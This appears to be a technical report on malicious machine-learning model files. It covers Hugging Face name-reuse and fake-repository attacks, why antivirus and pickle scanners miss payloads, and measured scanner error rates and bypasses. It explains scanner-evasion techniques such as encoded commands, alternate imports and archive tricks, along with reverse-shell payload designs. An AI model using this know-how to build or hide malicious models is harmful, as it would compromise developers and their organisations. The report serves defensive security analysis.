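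When a model is deleted, users at least get a warning, because requests fail until an attacker puts another model in its place. Users get no such warning when a model is transferred. Suppose one company buys another and moves its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs continue to work. If the old account is later deleted and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the unchanged programs get the attacker's model instead.

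Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 tested whether an attacker could use the name of a deleted Hugging Face account to run code on two commercial services. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered Hugging Face models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. Deploying the model gave them access to the environment running it. On Vertex AI, this was a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, they obtained the endpoint's permissions, which they described as an initial foothold in the customer's environment. They removed the malicious code after the tests.

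Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models with reclaimable names. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for orphaned models, and it stops customers from deploying any it finds. The researchers still considered the wider risk unresolved when they published in September.

Checking a fingerprint would catch this substitution, because the attacker can copy the name but cannot produce different files with the same commit identifier. The researchers therefore advise developers to request a specific commit. Curation does not compare checksums for Hugging Face models, but doing so would address the same weakness, at least for models already in the catalogue.

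### A fake OpenAI model at the top of the rankings

A malicious repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter became the top trending model on Hugging Face in May 2026. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

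The description differed from OpenAI's only in telling users to download the repository and run a script, `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux or macOS. The Python script began with a dummy model and fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. It then called a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum, but which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and passed it to PowerShell, Windows' command-line tool, in a hidden window.

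That command led through two more downloads to a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets. A scan of the weights would not have detected any of this. The attack worked only on Windows, and the script failed silently on other systems. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker could change the malware without making a new commit on Hugging Face.

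HiddenLayer considers the popularity figures almost certainly fake. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The number of real victims is unknown, and 244,000 would be a poor estimate, because the figure is probably inflated and downloading the files did not by itself start the attack. A company that treats popularity as evidence of safety would have trusted this repository more as the attacker inflated its numbers.

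A waiting period would probably have helped with Open-OSS/privacy-filter, since the repository rose in popularity and was discovered within about a day, and Hugging Face then removed it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with an almost identical script, which another account had uploaded on April 24, thirteen days before HiddenLayer identified the fake OpenAI model. A one-week hold on those six would have expired by then. Five of them had GGUF in their names, which might have reassured users who had learned to prefer data-only formats.

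### How JFrog and Sonatype cover models

JFrog and Sonatype both do more than the package checks above. JFrog announced support for Hugging Face in Artifactory in September 2023. In March 2025 it agreed to show its scan results on the hub, with a "JFrog Certified" mark for models that users can consider safer, according to DevOpsDigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* (2025). Sonatype launched model blocking and a Hugging Face proxy for Nexus Repository the same month, and extended Repository Firewall to Hugging Face models in April. There was already demand for these features, as Sonatype had seen more than 300,000 models in its customers' software over the previous year.

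Both vendors specifically look for malicious models. JFrog scans public models on Hugging Face every few hours and adds the malicious ones to a database. When a developer requests a model, Curation checks the Catalog, as it does for packages. A lookup is useful for models because a fresh scan would add to an already long download. Model files are so large that JFrog tells customers to raise two download timeouts to 86,400 seconds (one day).

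JFrog claims "verified intelligence across 97.1% of Hugging Face models", but doesn't define the phrase there. It may not mean a malware verdict for each model, since the Catalog also holds other facts, such as licences. If it does, the coverage is far better than the failures of the package checks would suggest. Nguyen and colleagues count more than two million models on Hugging Face, so the missing 2.9% would be at least 58,000 models. The percentage is also a share of models, so it gives little indication of how many of their commits, or of the files in each repository, JFrog has examined.

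JFrog also lists only 24 file extensions for model scanning. They include the common weight formats but not Python scripts or Windows batch files, and JFrog states that source code scanning does not apply to models. The malicious parts of Open-OSS/privacy-filter were a Python script and a batch file, so the documented scan would apparently have skipped them. JFrog could still have blocked the repository once somebody reported it, because its database also draws on outside intelligence.

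A verdict on one file can differ from a verdict on the repository that contains it. *Details for Hugging Face support*, from Sonatype Nexus Community, describes a browser extension that identifies models on the hub. It warns users to expect several components in one repository, because publishers often provide the same model in several formats. The extension supports weight files and their indexes. A clean result for the safetensors version does not show that the pickle version beside it is safe, let alone a script in the same folder.

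These protections also depend on configuration. JFrog's *Set Up Curation Settings for Model Packages* tells administrators to turn Curation on and make sure it covers the Hugging Face package type. A company that already uses Curation for npm may not have it enabled for models.

### What a catalogue verdict establishes

A "malicious" verdict is usually worth acting on. In JFrog's process, a scanner first finds that a model runs code when loaded, and a second system checks whether that code is harmful. The verdict can be wrong, but blocking one model out of two million rarely does a company much harm, and a developer can ask for a waiver.

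A bad verdict is much stronger evidence about a model than the absence of one. JFrog's AI Catalog, where developers choose models, displays a green "Allowed" badge on some of them. JFrog's *Viewing Curation Policy Status for AI Catalog Models* defines the badge to mean that no company policy currently blocks the model. By that definition, the badge could appear because the company has no policy that applies, but a developer could easily think it means someone has inspected the files and found them safe.

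The red "Blocked" badge refers to the latest version of a model, but a developer may be using an older commit, or the publisher may have added a new one since JFrog's last scan. JFrog scans every few hours, so a new commit should not go unscanned for long, but an attacker who steals an account name or a publisher's password could use that time to distribute a malicious model. A verdict is most informative when it specifies the exact commit and files scanned, and the developer loads that same commit.

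## Why does antivirus software miss malicious model files?

Antivirus software on a developer's computer or the company's file server may still scan a private model, or any other model without a catalogue verdict. Antivirus developers have spent decades learning to take unfamiliar files apart, but mostly the kinds that have traditionally spread malware, such as Windows programs, Office documents, web scripts and emails. Their products can often open a model file and reach the malicious part, but then fail to recognise it.

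ClamAV, a free antivirus engine from Cisco, is a good example because its code and manuals are public. Commercial vendors keep more of their methods secret, though their engines work in broadly similar stages.

### How an engine reaches a verdict

An antivirus engine starts by identifying the file's type. ClamAV's *File Type Magic* explains that the engine does this mainly by comparing the file with known byte sequences, which often come at the start. A ZIP archive, for example, normally begins with the letters PK. The type determines which parser (code that takes one format apart) the engine uses and which signatures it tries.

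ClamAV's documentation lists file types including executables, PDFs, disk images, scripts and compiled Python, but not pickle. ClamAV therefore usually labels a pickle "binary data", a catch-all. The 35-byte greeting shown earlier contains only printable characters and line breaks, so an engine could reasonably classify it as a text file.

Next, the engine unpacks anything that contains other files. ClamAV opens archives inside archives, to a default depth of 17 layers, and unpacks executables compressed with popular tools. It can therefore extract `data.pkl` from a PyTorch model's ZIP archive. But without a pickle parser, it can't separate the opcodes from their arguments or work out which function a REDUCE opcode would call.

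ClamAV analyses JavaScript much more thoroughly than pickles. It decodes hexadecimal text, gives variables uniform names, and handles scripts disguised with some simple tools. When a script passes text to `eval`, ClamAV parses that text as JavaScript too. A pickle can similarly pass text to Python's `exec`, but ClamAV has no equivalent step. The missing file type, at least, looks easy to add. ClamAV already recognises a Word document by the names of the files inside its ZIP archive, and could presumably recognise a PyTorch model by the name `data.pkl`.

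The engine then compares the file, and everything it has extracted, with a database of known malware. The simplest entries are hashes, which are checksums of whole malicious files. According to ClamAV's manual, these work only against static malware, which is identical in every copy. Moving a payload to another model, or changing a single weight, produces a new hash. A hash of the extracted `data.pkl` would still match if only the weights changed, because they are stored outside it, but it would stop matching if the attacker changed one character of the command.

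A byte signature is more flexible because it can match many different files that share a sequence of bytes found in malware and rarely anywhere else. A signature for the greeting might be the eleven bytes `cos\nsystem\n`, which import `os.system`. It would catch any pickle that imports the function in the same way, but miss one that uses STACK_GLOBAL, where `os` and `system` are separate strings with other bytes between them. It would also miss `posix.system`, another name for the same function on Linux.

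A signature based on the command has a similar weakness, because an attacker can encode the command. Base64, a common encoding that uses only 64 printable characters, turns `echo hello world` into `ZWNobyBoZWxsbyB3b3JsZA==`. Python can decode this with one standard function just before it runs the command. Defenders can write a signature for the encoded version too, but the attacker can just as easily choose another encoding.

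Signature writers also have to avoid false alarms. They can restrict a signature to one type of file, and ClamAV's documentation calls a signature that runs against every type "not ideal". Short signatures are particularly likely to cause false alarms in large models. In 140 GB of random bytes, a given four-byte sequence would appear about 33 times by chance. Real weights aren't random, but a signature for model files clearly has to be longer than four bytes or tied to a particular position. An eleven-byte signature would make accidental matches very unlikely.

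Heuristics are rules that flag suspicious features instead of known malware. ClamAV can flag damaged executables and Office documents that contain macros, which are small programs stored in a document, but both alerts are off by default. Macros are probably the closest parallel to pickle's function calls, since both also appear in many harmless files.

Some engines also use emulation, which means running part of a program in a simulated computer to see what it unpacks or tries to do. Vendors build emulators mainly for processor instructions and common scripting languages. Pickle opcodes are neither, so the engine would need to emulate the pickle virtual machine, plus enough of Python to follow any code passed to `exec`.

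### Files too large to scan

A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. *clamd.conf*, the manual page for the settings of the antivirus engine ClamAV, gives a default limit of 100 MB per file. An administrator can raise the limit, but ClamAV's design prevents it from scanning anything over 2 GB. VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus engines on each uploaded file, accepts files of up to 650 MB, according to its *Get a URL for uploading large files*.

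Scanners for cloud storage accept much larger files. Microsoft says that Defender for Storage, which scans files in Azure, accepts files of up to 50 GB. Amazon's GuardDuty accepts up to 100 GB. AWS's *Quotas in Malware Protection for S3* describes this limit as fixed, although customers can ask support for an exception.

| Scanner | Largest file | Weights that fit at 16 bits | Result for a larger file |
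|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, default setting | 100 MB | About 50 million | Skipped, with no alert by default |
| ClamAV, highest possible setting | 2 GB | About 1 billion | No scan possible |
| VirusTotal | 650 MB | About 325 million | Over the upload limit |
| Microsoft Defender for Storage | 50 GB | 25 billion | Reported as "Not scanned" |
| Amazon GuardDuty | 100 GB | 50 billion | Reported as "Unsupported" |

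None of these scanners could accept the 140 GB model as a single file. But publishers usually split such a model into several files, and the size limits apply to each one. If the model were split into 30 equal files, each would be about 4.7 GB, small enough for both cloud services but still too large for ClamAV and VirusTotal.

The file-size limits of cloud malware scanners have risen a great deal. Microsoft's limit was previously 2 GB, and Amazon's was 5 GB until September 2025, according to AWS's *Malware Protection for S3 Expands File Size and Archive Scanning Limits* (2025).

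How a scanner reports an oversized file matters as much as the size limit itself. Microsoft labels the file "Not scanned" and gives its size as the reason. AWS returns "Unsupported" with a code for the exceeded limit. A company can configure its systems to treat either result as a failure. ClamAV has an alert for files that exceed its limits, but it is off by default. In a note added to the ClamAV manual on Open Build Service, a site for preparing Linux software, a Linux packager warns that such files come back marked "OK". An automatic process that treats "OK" as clean would accept a model that ClamAV had not scanned.

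ClamAV can also stop partway through a file. By default, it scans at most 400 MB of data for each input, and it counts both an archive and the files inside it. A 250 MB PyTorch archive therefore counts as about 500 MB, since PyTorch does not compress its archives. If an administrator raises the file limit but not the 400 MB limit, the scan will end before it covers all the contents. Whether it reaches `data.pkl` before stopping depends on the order of files in the archive, which the person who builds the archive can choose. By default, the scan also stops after two minutes.

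VirusTotal warns that some engines time out on or don't scan files above 200 MB, well below its maximum file size, so it recommends submitting the inner files of a large bundle separately. This is good advice for PyTorch models, since a scanner that has `data.pkl` doesn't need to read gigabytes of weights. But files uploaded to VirusTotal become available to its community, so a company should be cautious about submitting part of a private model.

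Splitting an oversized file into arbitrary pieces is a poor way around the size limits. Microsoft warns that a scanner may treat a piece containing only the start of the file as corrupt and a piece containing only the end as harmless.

File-size limits don't explain every miss, since two of the malicious PyTorch files that Rapid7 found were only 495 bytes each, and every scanner in the table accepts files that small. The limits matter more when an attacker adds code to a genuine model. If that model's file is larger than 2 GB, ClamAV can't scan all of it under any settings.

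### Protect AI's test of consumer antivirus

In *Model Files are Invisible Viruses*, Protect AI, the company behind Insights DB, tested five consumer antivirus products on malicious model files. The article is undated but was probably written in 2024. It promotes a scanner called Guardian, and Tech Newsday's *New tool protects open source AI from malware and code compromise* (2024) reported on the company's new model scanner in January of that year. An archived copy of Protect AI's research page from November 21, 2024 already lists the article.

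The researchers trained a small classifier with XGBoost, a popular library for models based on decision trees, on just six rows of data. They saved it as a pickle and made three malicious versions:

- The first contained a Python reverse shell in plain text.
- The second contained the same reverse shell in base64.
- The third used Meterpreter, a well-known remote-control program from the Metasploit toolkit, which security testers and criminals both use.

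The first version even included the word "meterpreter" in an unused variable, as an extra clue for the antivirus products. AVG and Avast, which are nearly identical products from the same company, caught the plain reverse shell, but Microsoft Defender, Bitdefender and Malwarebytes missed it. None of the five caught the base64 version, and Malwarebytes missed Meterpreter as well. Gmail also delivered the Meterpreter file as an attachment, with a notice that Gmail had scanned it.

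The files must have been small, so size limits can't explain these results. The difference between the plain and encoded versions suggests that AVG and Avast recognised some of the command's text but did not decode the base64 or recognise the surrounding function call.

Protect AI sells Guardian and recommends its own scanners at the end of its article. It also reported that its open-source tool, ModelScan, caught every payload in the test. Because the company chose the payloads and used only one of each kind, the test can't provide a detection rate for any product. The article describes scans of files on disk, not what the products did when someone loaded a model. Still, missing an undisguised reverse shell is a serious failure, and the article includes the code for repeating that part of the test. The results show how these products performed at the time, and their makers may have added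 signatures since.

### What changed in 2025

In August 2025, Cisco announced that the ClamAV antivirus engine could detect dangerous deserialisation in files with the common PyTorch and pickle extensions `.pt` and `.pkl`. Hugging Face had already been running ClamAV for a few years. The new checks take milliseconds and arrive through ordinary signature updates, without a new version of the program. Cisco also agreed to scan every public file uploaded to Hugging Face. Cisco described ClamAV as the only antivirus engine on VirusTotal that focused on AI risks. If that was true, dozens of other engines had no special checks for models.

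Version 1.5.0 followed in October, and its release notes announced that the engine could identify an initial set of AI model files, which it had previously labelled as binary data (ClamAV, 2025). In *Add CL_TYPE_AI_MODEL and associated file type magic signatures*, Snyder listed the recognised formats as GGUF, ONNX and TensorFlow Lite. Pickle, PyTorch and safetensors were among the "additional types to consider", so the new label did not cover pickle, which is riskier than GGUF. Snyder added no parsers for the recognised formats, and apart from the label, the engine treated these files like other binary data.

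This is consistent with Cisco's announcement, because a signature can match part of a pickle without a pickle parser. ClamAV's updates can also include small detection programs that do more than compare bytes. Cisco did not say which method it uses for models, so it is hard to tell how easily an attacker could get around the new checks.

It is also unclear how the promise to scan every file fits with ClamAV's 2 GB limit. Cisco's scanning system could extract the pickle from a large archive first, but the announcement doesn't mention this step.

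Version 1.5.0 also lets ClamAV record "weak" signatures, which don't raise an alert on their own, and its developers plan to let other signatures depend on them. This may eventually help ClamAV detect malicious pickles. An import of `getattr` is weak evidence because YOLO models need it, but the same import next to a long encoded command would be much more suspicious.

ClamAV had still not announced a pickle parser in late 2026. Its only releases that year, up to version 1.5.5 on November 18, were security patches (ClamAV, 2026). Version 1.5.5 fixed ten vulnerabilities in ClamAV itself, mostly in the code that handles particular formats, such as compressed executables and old Windows help files. Each new parser adds some risk to the scanner because it has to read files that attackers have deliberately malformed. This may be one reason for the developers' caution, though they haven't said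 so.

VirusTotal's results also began to appear on Hugging Face in October 2025. Users there can see whether VirusTotal has flagged a file as unsafe and follow a link to the full report. VirusTotal's announcement (2025) said it was also adding support for picklescan, safepickle and ModelScan, three tools designed for model and pickle files, and developing Code Insight, which uses language models to explain what code does. These additions suggest that VirusTotal did not consider its general antivirus engines sufficient for models.

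*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) reports that neither ClamAV nor VirusTotal flagged any of the malicious samples the researchers had uploaded to Hugging Face. Of three older samples, ClamAV flagged none and VirusTotal flagged one, which only one of its 77 engines detected. The researchers made only a few samples of their own and designed them to evade scanners, so the results do not indicate how much everyday malware gets through. They do show that a clean result from both services is weak evidence that a pickle contains no malicious code from a capable attacker.

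Scan results may also be out of date. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each commit triggers a ClamAV scan of the repository's files. The page mentions no other trigger, so a file unchanged since 2024 might still have a result from before Cisco's new signatures. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. When ClamAV finds something, Hugging Face displays a warning and advises the owner to remove the file, but leaves the decision to the owner and the person downloading it.

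### What endpoint monitoring can catch

Antivirus software may also be able to detect a malicious model when someone loads it. Many security products monitor programs as they run on a laptop or server, recording which other programs they start, which files they open and which network addresses they contact. This endpoint monitoring can stop a program that behaves suspiciously even if a scan of the file found nothing.

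Protect AI's reverse shell shows why monitoring a model's behaviour as it loads can work. When Python loads the model, the payload opens a network connection to the attacker, redirects its input and output through that connection, and starts `bash`, a standard Linux command line. Loading a classifier rarely requires any of this. The base64 version hides the command's text from a file scanner but behaves the same way, because Python must decode the command before running it.

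Real attacks have often been just as visible. HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) describes three malicious pickles, found in public repositories, that deployed Cobalt Strike, Metasploit and Mythic. Antivirus companies had studied these tools for controlling other people's computers long before they appeared in models. A monitor could also have detected the shell commands in the files that Rapid7 found.

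Microsoft says in its documentation that Defender for Storage is more likely to miss malware than Defender for Endpoint, its product for individual machines, even though both use the same engine and signatures. The storage version uses static analysis and limited emulation, and can't observe a program as it runs. It also lacks some context, such as whether Windows has marked a file as coming from the internet and whether the file is in a sensitive system folder.

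However, monitoring helps only once the attacker's code is already running, with all the permissions of the person who loaded the model. A payload that reads a password from an environment variable and sends it to a server may finish in less than a second. If the monitor only raises an alert, or stops the program too late, the company has to assume the password was stolen and replace it.

Some payloads are also much harder to notice than a reverse shell. Data scientists' Python programs routinely read large files and contact outside servers, so a small upload to a common web service may not stand out. Trail of Bits raised the possibility of code that alters the model's weights in memory, which need not start another program or contact a server. A payload can also wait for a certain date or computer name, so loading the model once on a monitored test machine could produce nothing unusual even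 though the payload would run later or on another computer.

Monitoring software must also run on the machine that loads the model. Companies commonly install it on employees' laptops, but a model may run on a rented server or in a container that exists for only a few minutes. In Unit 42's test on Vertex AI, monitoring software on the developer's laptop would not have detected the reverse shell, which started in Google's cloud.

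Even when antivirus software detects a malicious model file, it at first protects only one machine. If the company's artefact repository holds a copy, anyone else who requests the model will get the same file, perhaps on a server with no monitoring, until somebody removes or blocks that copy.

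## How do dedicated pickle scanners work, and what do they miss?

A dedicated pickle scanner can read pickle opcodes, which most antivirus engines can't, so it can list the functions and classes that a file will import without importing any of them. Most scanners then look those names up in a list, so their results depend on finding the right pickle, reading it to the end and having the right names on the list.

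### From a file to a list of names

A scanner first has to find the pickle. In a current PyTorch file it is `data.pkl`, inside a ZIP archive, but older versions of PyTorch stored several pickles one after another or put them in a TAR archive. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) lists eight formats that people call PyTorch files. The scanner identifies the format from the file's extension, contents or both, and then unpacks any archive.

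Next, the scanner reads the opcodes in order. Python's `pickletools` module can do this without executing anything, and Hugging Face uses it for the import scan on its hub. STACK_GLOBAL is harder to handle than GLOBAL because the scanner has to track the text that earlier opcodes put on the stack.

The result for the 35-byte greeting is a single name, `os.system`. An ordinary table of weights gives `collections.OrderedDict` and a few PyTorch functions and types for rebuilding tensors.

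Scanners of this type mostly ignore the arguments a pickle passes to each function. A file that uses `os.system` to print a greeting gets the same verdict as one that uses it to open a reverse shell. This does little harm, because rebuilding a model doesn't require `os.system`. It matters much more for `getattr`, which YOLO models use and attackers can also use.

Scanning this way is fast. When Qin and colleagues timed three scanners on a laptop, using files of up to 31.7 GB, the scanners averaged between 0.16 and 0.25 seconds per file.

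### Blocking bad names or accepting good ones

ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner, relies mainly on a denylist. PickleScan, the open-source tool behind Hugging Face's import scan, combines a denylist with a list of names known to be safe. Fickling, a free tool from Trail of Bits, has a mode for machine-learning files that accepts only names on an allowlist. PyTorch's weights-only loader does the same. The tools differ most in how they treat names their developers never considered.

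| Tool | Known dangerous name | Known safe name | Unknown name | When it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Flags | Passes | Passes | Before loading |
| PickleScan | "Dangerous" | Passes | "Suspicious" | Before loading |
| Fickling, machine-learning mode | Blocks | Accepts | Blocks | During loading |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | Blocks | Accepts | Blocks | During loading |

Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* argues that a denylist can never be complete, because it would have to cover the dangerous functions in virtually every Python library. An allowlist can be short, since most popular models import the same few names. Trail of Bits allows a name only if it cannot run code, read or change an object's attributes, import anything else or start loading another pickle. `getattr` fails this test because it reads attributes.

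JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view. It warns that a strict allowlist slows developers down and encourages them to switch it off, and it recommends a denylist that a research team keeps up to date. Both companies are defending their own products, but each has identified a real problem, because an incomplete denylist lets attacks through and an incomplete allowlist blocks working models.

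Fickling also translates the pickle into readable Python code, without running it, and looks for suspicious features in that code. In one example from Trail of Bits, it reports that the file imports `system` and never uses the result of calling it. The import is the stronger sign of malware, but the unused result is also useful evidence because a legitimate model file normally calls a function to get an object it needs.

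### PyTorch's weights-only loader

The weights-only loader, now the default in `torch.load`, is PyTorch's restricted unpickler. It stops with an error when a pickle refers to a name outside the allowlist.

Qin and colleagues reproduce the list from version 2.13. It contains a few basic Python types, `OrderedDict` and a similar class for counting items, PyTorch's number types, its tensor and storage classes, and the functions that rebuild tensors. These are enough for most files that hold only weights. Developers can add names to the list for a model they trust.

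The same code enforces the list and opens the file, so the loader can't look for the pickle in the wrong place, as a scanner can. If the pickle is damaged partway through, the loader has still checked every import before the damage.

The main weakness is that when the loader refuses a legitimate model, the developer can remove the protection completely in a few seconds by setting `weights_only` to false, instead of reviewing the missing names and adding them one by one. The survey by Kellas and colleagues suggests that such refusals are fairly common. The restriction also covers only `torch.load`, so it doesn't apply when a program opens a scikit-learn model with joblib, another common library for saving Python objects.

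The default list isn't a guarantee either, since Pradhan and colleagues report an attack that gets past it.

### What Hugging Face runs on each upload

Hugging Face shows results from five scanners. It runs ClamAV and the PickleScan import check itself, and adds results from JFrog, VirusTotal and Protect AI's commercial scanner, Guardian.

| Scanner | What it examines | What a warning means |
|---|---|---|
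| ClamAV | Every file, using malware signatures | Something in the file matches a signature |
| PickleScan | Names that a pickle imports | At least one name is dangerous or unfamiliar |
| Guardian | Pickle, Keras and several other formats | The file can run code or has another known weakness |
| JFrog | Code inside model files | The code looks harmful after analysis |
| VirusTotal | Verdicts from dozens of antivirus engines | At least one engine flagged the file |

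These warnings can easily conflict even when every scanner is working correctly. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, Guardian treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe whatever the code does, because an attacker can make a harmful payload look innocent. JFrog's scanner tries to work out what the code does. Its goal is to reduce false positives, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. A harmless model with unusual loading code could therefore get a warning from Guardian and a clean result from JFrog.

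Hugging Face scans the imports in pickle files. It lists the imported names beside each file, highlights suspicious ones and labels the file "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". In Qin and colleagues' survey of new, popular repositories, 5,840 files were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". About a third of the files with a result were therefore labelled "caution", and developers who see that label so often will probably stop reading it.

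A "safe" label means only that every name the scanner found was on its list of harmless names. Hugging Face says that it maintains its lists on a best-effort basis and does not actively audit Python packages, and that the scan is "not 100% foolproof".

The import scan had no valid result for 685 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey, or about 7%. The most popular of these, a file from IBM's Granite project, had 2.6 million monthly downloads. The researchers disassembled all 685 and found nothing malicious, so a missing result is not a sign of an attack, though it doesn't show that a file is safe. A program that blocks only files labelled "unsafe" would let all 685 through.

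### The vendors' own figures

Protect AI began scanning Hugging Face in October 2024. The company reports that by April 1, 2025, it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each model has its own repository, that is nearly 4% of the repositories scanned. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, flags code execution regardless of intent, so a flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. Protect AI doesn't say how many of the issues turned out to be attacks.

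JFrog (2025) analysed all the models that Hugging Face's pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% of them were harmless. One was a test file whose name indicated that any detection would be a false positive. The scanners had flagged it because it used `getattr` to fetch a YOLO model's `forward` method, which processes an image.

JFrog published this figure to introduce a competing scanner, and its own staff decided which alerts were false. But other researchers have found similar results. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that about 98% of flags were wrong, and all 21 "unsafe" files in Qin and colleagues' survey were harmless.

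The 96% figure is the share of alerts that were wrong. The false-positive rate is different: it is the share of harmless files that get an alert. When malicious files are rare, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a hub has 100,000 harmless pickles and 100 malicious ones, and a scanner catches every malicious file but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 1,100 alerts, of which 1,000 (91%) will be false.

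JFrog says its scanner eliminates these false alarms, but doesn't give the rate at which the scanner misses malicious models. It also reports that more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face were marked "suspicious" in March 2025, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. Many were TensorFlow models marked only because they contained a type of layer that can hold Python code. JFrog found a model in which that layer ran a command, and it had the same label as the harmless ones.

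### Testing three scanners on the same files

The most informative comparison so far is by Qin and colleagues, who ran ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle files. The malicious files included real attacks, earlier researchers' demonstrations and nine files that Qin's team made to test known or suspected blind spots.

| Scanner | Files scanned, of 1,051 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
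|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% |

The error rates cover only the files that each scanner managed to process, so they understate how many malicious files were missed, particularly by ModelScan. ModelScan reported seven malicious files as safe, which was 8.4% of the malicious files it scanned, so it must have scanned about 83 and failed on the other nine. In total, it gave no warning for about 16 of the 92 malicious files (17%). PickleScan's 0% also leaves out at least seven malicious files that it failed to scan.

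If a company blocked every file that a scanner couldn't process, ModelScan would block about 26% of the harmless files, mostly because the scan failed, and PickleScan would block about 29%. ModelScan's much lower false-positive rate would therefore give it little practical advantage.

The harmless files include the 685 pickles without a valid Hugging Face result and the 21 that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled "unsafe", so they are not a typical sample of the hub and are probably harder than average to scan. PickleScan raised false alarms on 177 of these 706 files (25.1%). ModelScan and Fickling also flagged all 21 of the "unsafe" files.

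PickleScan's false-positive rate depends heavily on whether flagging an unknown import counts as an alarm. Qin and colleagues appear to have counted it, because they credit PickleScan with detecting two attacks in which it flagged only an unknown import. Ohayon and colleagues counted only files that PickleScan reported as infected. Both teams tested about 250 of the same harmless files, from a collection that Kellas and colleagues had assembled. On these files, PickleScan's false-positive rate was about 7% in the test by Ohayon and colleagues and about 38% in the test by Qin and colleagues, though the second figure is inferred from the published totals.

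The choice of harmless files matters just as much, and a pickle scanner's false-positive rate means little without a description of them. Ohayon and colleagues also collected 648 harmless files from Hugging Face, and PickleScan flagged every one as infected. This is probably because the researchers collected files containing names on PickleScan's denylist, such as the very common `training_args.bin` files, which use `getattr`.

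The results for ModelScan are harder to explain. It flagged every harmless file in both sets that Ohayon and colleagues tested, including the 250 or so shared ones, but raised fewer than 40 false alarms in Qin and colleagues' much larger test. Such opposite results on nearly the same files can't be due to the files themselves. Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue that ModelScan reported as a detection, which could explain the gap, as could a different version of the tool, if they used one.

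Qin and colleagues were also promoting their own scanner, DITTO, which did better than all three, and this is a reason for some caution about the comparison. But they describe the existing tools' failures specifically enough for the tools' developers to check them.

### Why two tests of Fickling disagree

Trail of Bits reports that Fickling classified 99% of safe files correctly, but Qin and colleagues report that it flagged 99.5% of safe files. Both results can be right because Fickling has two checks, and the tests almost certainly used different ones.

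The PyPI page *Fickling* describes two checks for pickle files. After a developer turns on the machine-learning mode with `activate_safe_ml_environment()`, Fickling compares every import with an allowlist of names from machine-learning libraries. The generic check handles any kind of pickle and runs when somebody uses the `--check-safety` option on the command line or opens a file with `fickling.load()`.

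The 99% figure is for the machine-learning mode. Trail of Bits built its allowlist by examining 3,000 pickles from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and adding the harmless names. It then tested the list on clean files from public repositories and on malicious files it made by injecting payloads into clean ones. Fickling caught all the malicious files. The result for clean files may be optimistic, because Trail of Bits does not say whether it tested files other than the 3,000 it had used to build the list, and because less popular models probably use more unusual names.

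Qin and colleagues don't name the command they ran, but their description fits the generic check. They attribute the false alarms to a default allowlist that contains only a few built-in Python names, such as `set` and `bool`. According to *PYSEC-2026-1372*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, part of Fickling's analysis also looks for imports from outside Python's standard library. PyTorch is not in the standard library, so even an ordinary PyTorch file would trigger it.

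The Fickling version is a less likely explanation. Qin and colleagues used the latest one available, and their survey includes repositories created up to the end of June 2026. This suggests version 0.1.11, from May, or 0.1.12, since 0.1.13 came out only in November. Version 0.1.11 had a serious bug in the generic check, but it would have made Fickling more lenient. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026), the check was supposed to compare imports with the machine-learning allowlist, but it skipped them all because another part of the analysis had already marked them as reported. Fickling could therefore rate a file "likely safe" even though it imported a dangerous name missing from the denylist, and `fickling.load()` would then open it. Trail of Bits fixed this in version 0.1.12.

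Ohayon and colleagues found that Fickling passed 85.7% of the harmless files in their own collection and caught 57.1% of the malicious ones, which matches neither earlier figure. The collection has 648 harmless files and 79 malicious ones, and neither percentage works out to a whole number of files, so Fickling probably gave a verdict on only some of them. Ohayon and colleagues identify the Fickling version by a commit but don't say which of its warnings they counted.

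To get close to the 99% result, a company therefore has to use the machine-learning mode. That mode works inside the Python program that loads the model, so it is really a restricted loader. A company that runs the command-line check on a folder of PyTorch files instead can expect a warning for nearly every file.

### When the scanner looks in the wrong place

PickleScan is the most widely studied of these tools, and security companies found several ways to bypass it in 2025. Many of the flaws arose because PickleScan used its own code to unpack model files, and PyTorch sometimes unpacked the same file differently.

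Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four vulnerabilities in PickleScan, two of which let an attacker hide a pickle from the scanner. PickleScan selected files within an archive by extension, so it could miss a second pickle with an unusual extension that PyTorch would still load (CVE-2025-1889). An attacker could also alter settings in the ZIP archive so that PickleScan missed a pickle that PyTorch could still read (CVE-2025-1945). PickleScan's maintainer had fixed all four vulnerabilities by version 0.0.23.

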